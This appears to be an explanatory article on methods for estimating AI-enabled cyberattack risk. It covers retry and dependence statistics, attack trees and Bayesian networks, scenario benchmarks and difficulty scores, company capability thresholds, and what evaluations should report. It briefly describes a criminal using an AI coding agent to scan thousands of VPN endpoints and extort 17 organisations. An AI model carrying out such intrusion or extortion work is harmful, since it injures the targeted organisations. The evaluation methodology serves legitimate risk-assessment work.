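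The expected number of successes and the chance of at least one success differ more when attempts fail for shared reasons. If every attempt succeeds on 4% of networks and none succeeds on the rest, 50 attempts against a randomly chosen network have an expected 2 successes but only a 0.04 chance of at least one. The two measures are close when the attempts are independent and the expected number is small. For example, five independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, have an expected 0.20 successes and a 0.18 chance of at least one.

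Dependence between targets changes the chance of an extreme loss but not the expected loss. If each of 50 targets has a 4% chance of being breached and the outcomes are independent, the chance of more than five breaches is about 1.4%. If all 50 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of 50 breaches is 4%. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which an expected value can't provide.

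In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues aim to estimate both the expected impact and the annual probability of at least one successful incident. To estimate that probability, an analyst has to know which attempts tend to fail together. For example, a phishing campaign may send thousands of emails, and a poorly written message may fail with every recipient. In one scenario, Murray and colleagues treat preparation for the campaign as always successful and account for its quality in the later steps. This can give a correct expected total, but an analyst who then treated the emails as independent would overestimate the chance of at least one success.

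### The case against detailed attack trees

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees but decided they were too detailed for this purpose. A tree for one typical network can't capture how AI's help varies between networks, and data on specific network setups are sparse. A large tree may also need more estimates than experts can provide, especially if each depends on several others. Even the ransomware model, with ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability, needed 50 estimates from each expert, all with ranges and explanations. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part.

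Smaller steps aren't always easier to estimate. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine different ways of carrying out the same small step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any coherent attack.

These are good reasons not to build a huge tree from expert opinion, but they are weaker for steps that testers can measure. For example, Jiang and colleagues' 1,148 generated networks provide conditional success rates that don't depend on one typical network or an expert's guess. Such networks may still differ from real ones, and they don't show whether a victim will pay a ransom.

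Asking for fewer estimates also doesn't remove the assumptions behind them. An expert who gives 0.65 for movement between machines must have some mix of networks and some number of retries in mind, but other people can't see or change those assumptions. A small tree for that one tactic would make them explicit without requiring a tree for the whole attack. The method in the methodology paper allows for this, because Murray and colleagues embed tree fragments in a Bayesian network. They calculate steps shared by several paths separately so that combining the paths doesn't add attempts.

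### Scenario tests and difficulty scores

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees to design tests. Irregular derives the trees from real incidents and builds new simulated environments around them. These environments include simulated employees with varying levels of caution and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. A test can cover a single task, a path along one branch of the tree, or a whole campaign with several possible paths.

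The success rate for a path belongs at that path's branch of the attack tree, and the success rate for a campaign belongs at the root. Irregular measures how well models recover from errors, but its description doesn't include the number of runs per scenario or a rule for how many attempts a model gets. Irregular acknowledges that it hasn't fully explored how sampling settings affect the results.

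Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score how difficult a scenario would be for people, usually from 0 to 10. Evaluators score each step and then combine the scores s₁ to sₙ with a planning score O for the whole scenario:

O/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)).

Subtracting n − 1 means that a step with a score of 0 adds nothing to the total. The hardest step has the most influence, and the total is never lower than that step's score. Ten steps that each score 3.0 give a total of 5.3 before planning is added.

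The formula has no term for the number of attempts, and its result isn't a probability, but it resembles one of the earlier models of retries. If e^s were the average number of attempts a step needs, the sum of these values would be the average total number of attempts for an attacker who keeps all progress. For an attacker who restarts the whole chain after every failure, the values would be multiplied instead, which is equivalent to adding the scores and gives a combined score of 30 in this example. This is only an analogy, since Irregular bases the scores on human skill.

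Irregular also suggests reading the score as a measure of how much a model helps its user. On this reading, a model that can complete an expert-level step provides expert-level capability. How much the model helps also depends on how often it succeeds and how many attempts the user can make.

### Thresholds that leave out the number of attempts

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines the capability levels that AI companies use to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The definitions it quotes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon refer to abilities such as automating an attack from start to finish, but they give no success rate or number of attempts, so it is unclear whether a model that succeeds in 1 run out of 100 has crossed the threshold.

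Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine different kinds of evidence and to set thresholds that are easier to measure. A Bayesian network can represent retries if it includes whether the target has the weakness and the number of attempts as separate variables. In the earlier case where 60% of networks have the weakness that A1 needs, increasing the number of attempts from three to ten raises the probability of entry from 0.525 to 0.599. A threshold could then specify a probability of success within a given number of attempts.

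### What an assessment should report

Other analysts can recompute a result only if they know what the assessment counts as one attempt. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal who used an AI coding agent to scan thousands of VPN endpoints (entry points for remote users) and extort 17 organisations in a month. The success rate per endpoint is below 1%. The rate per organisation that the agent seriously tried to enter could be much higher, but calculating it requires knowing how many of those there were.

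For each task, an assessment should give the number of runs, n, and the number of successes, c. Readers can then estimate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n, calculate confidence intervals and see whether the failures are concentrated in a few tasks. The assessment should also state whether n includes refusals and runs that ended because of technical faults.

The budget per run should cover tokens, actions and time. Reporting how much of it successful runs used also helps, because if nearly all successes came in the first tenth of the budget, an attacker could set a lower limit and make many more runs for the same money.

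Testers should describe separately what they reset in the target, such as locked accounts and old alerts, and what they reset in the agent, such as its memory of earlier failures. They should also state how much progress an agent keeps when a step fails within a run.

Finally, the assessment should state what happens after an alert, whether the detection probability applies to an action, a step or a full run, and whether the success rate already includes failures caused by detection. If a test had no defenders, the assessment should label its results as applying to an unmonitored network. If there are no data on detection, the assessment can still give the result for several values of the detection probability d, such as 0, 0.05 and 0.2, to show how much the estimate depends on it.
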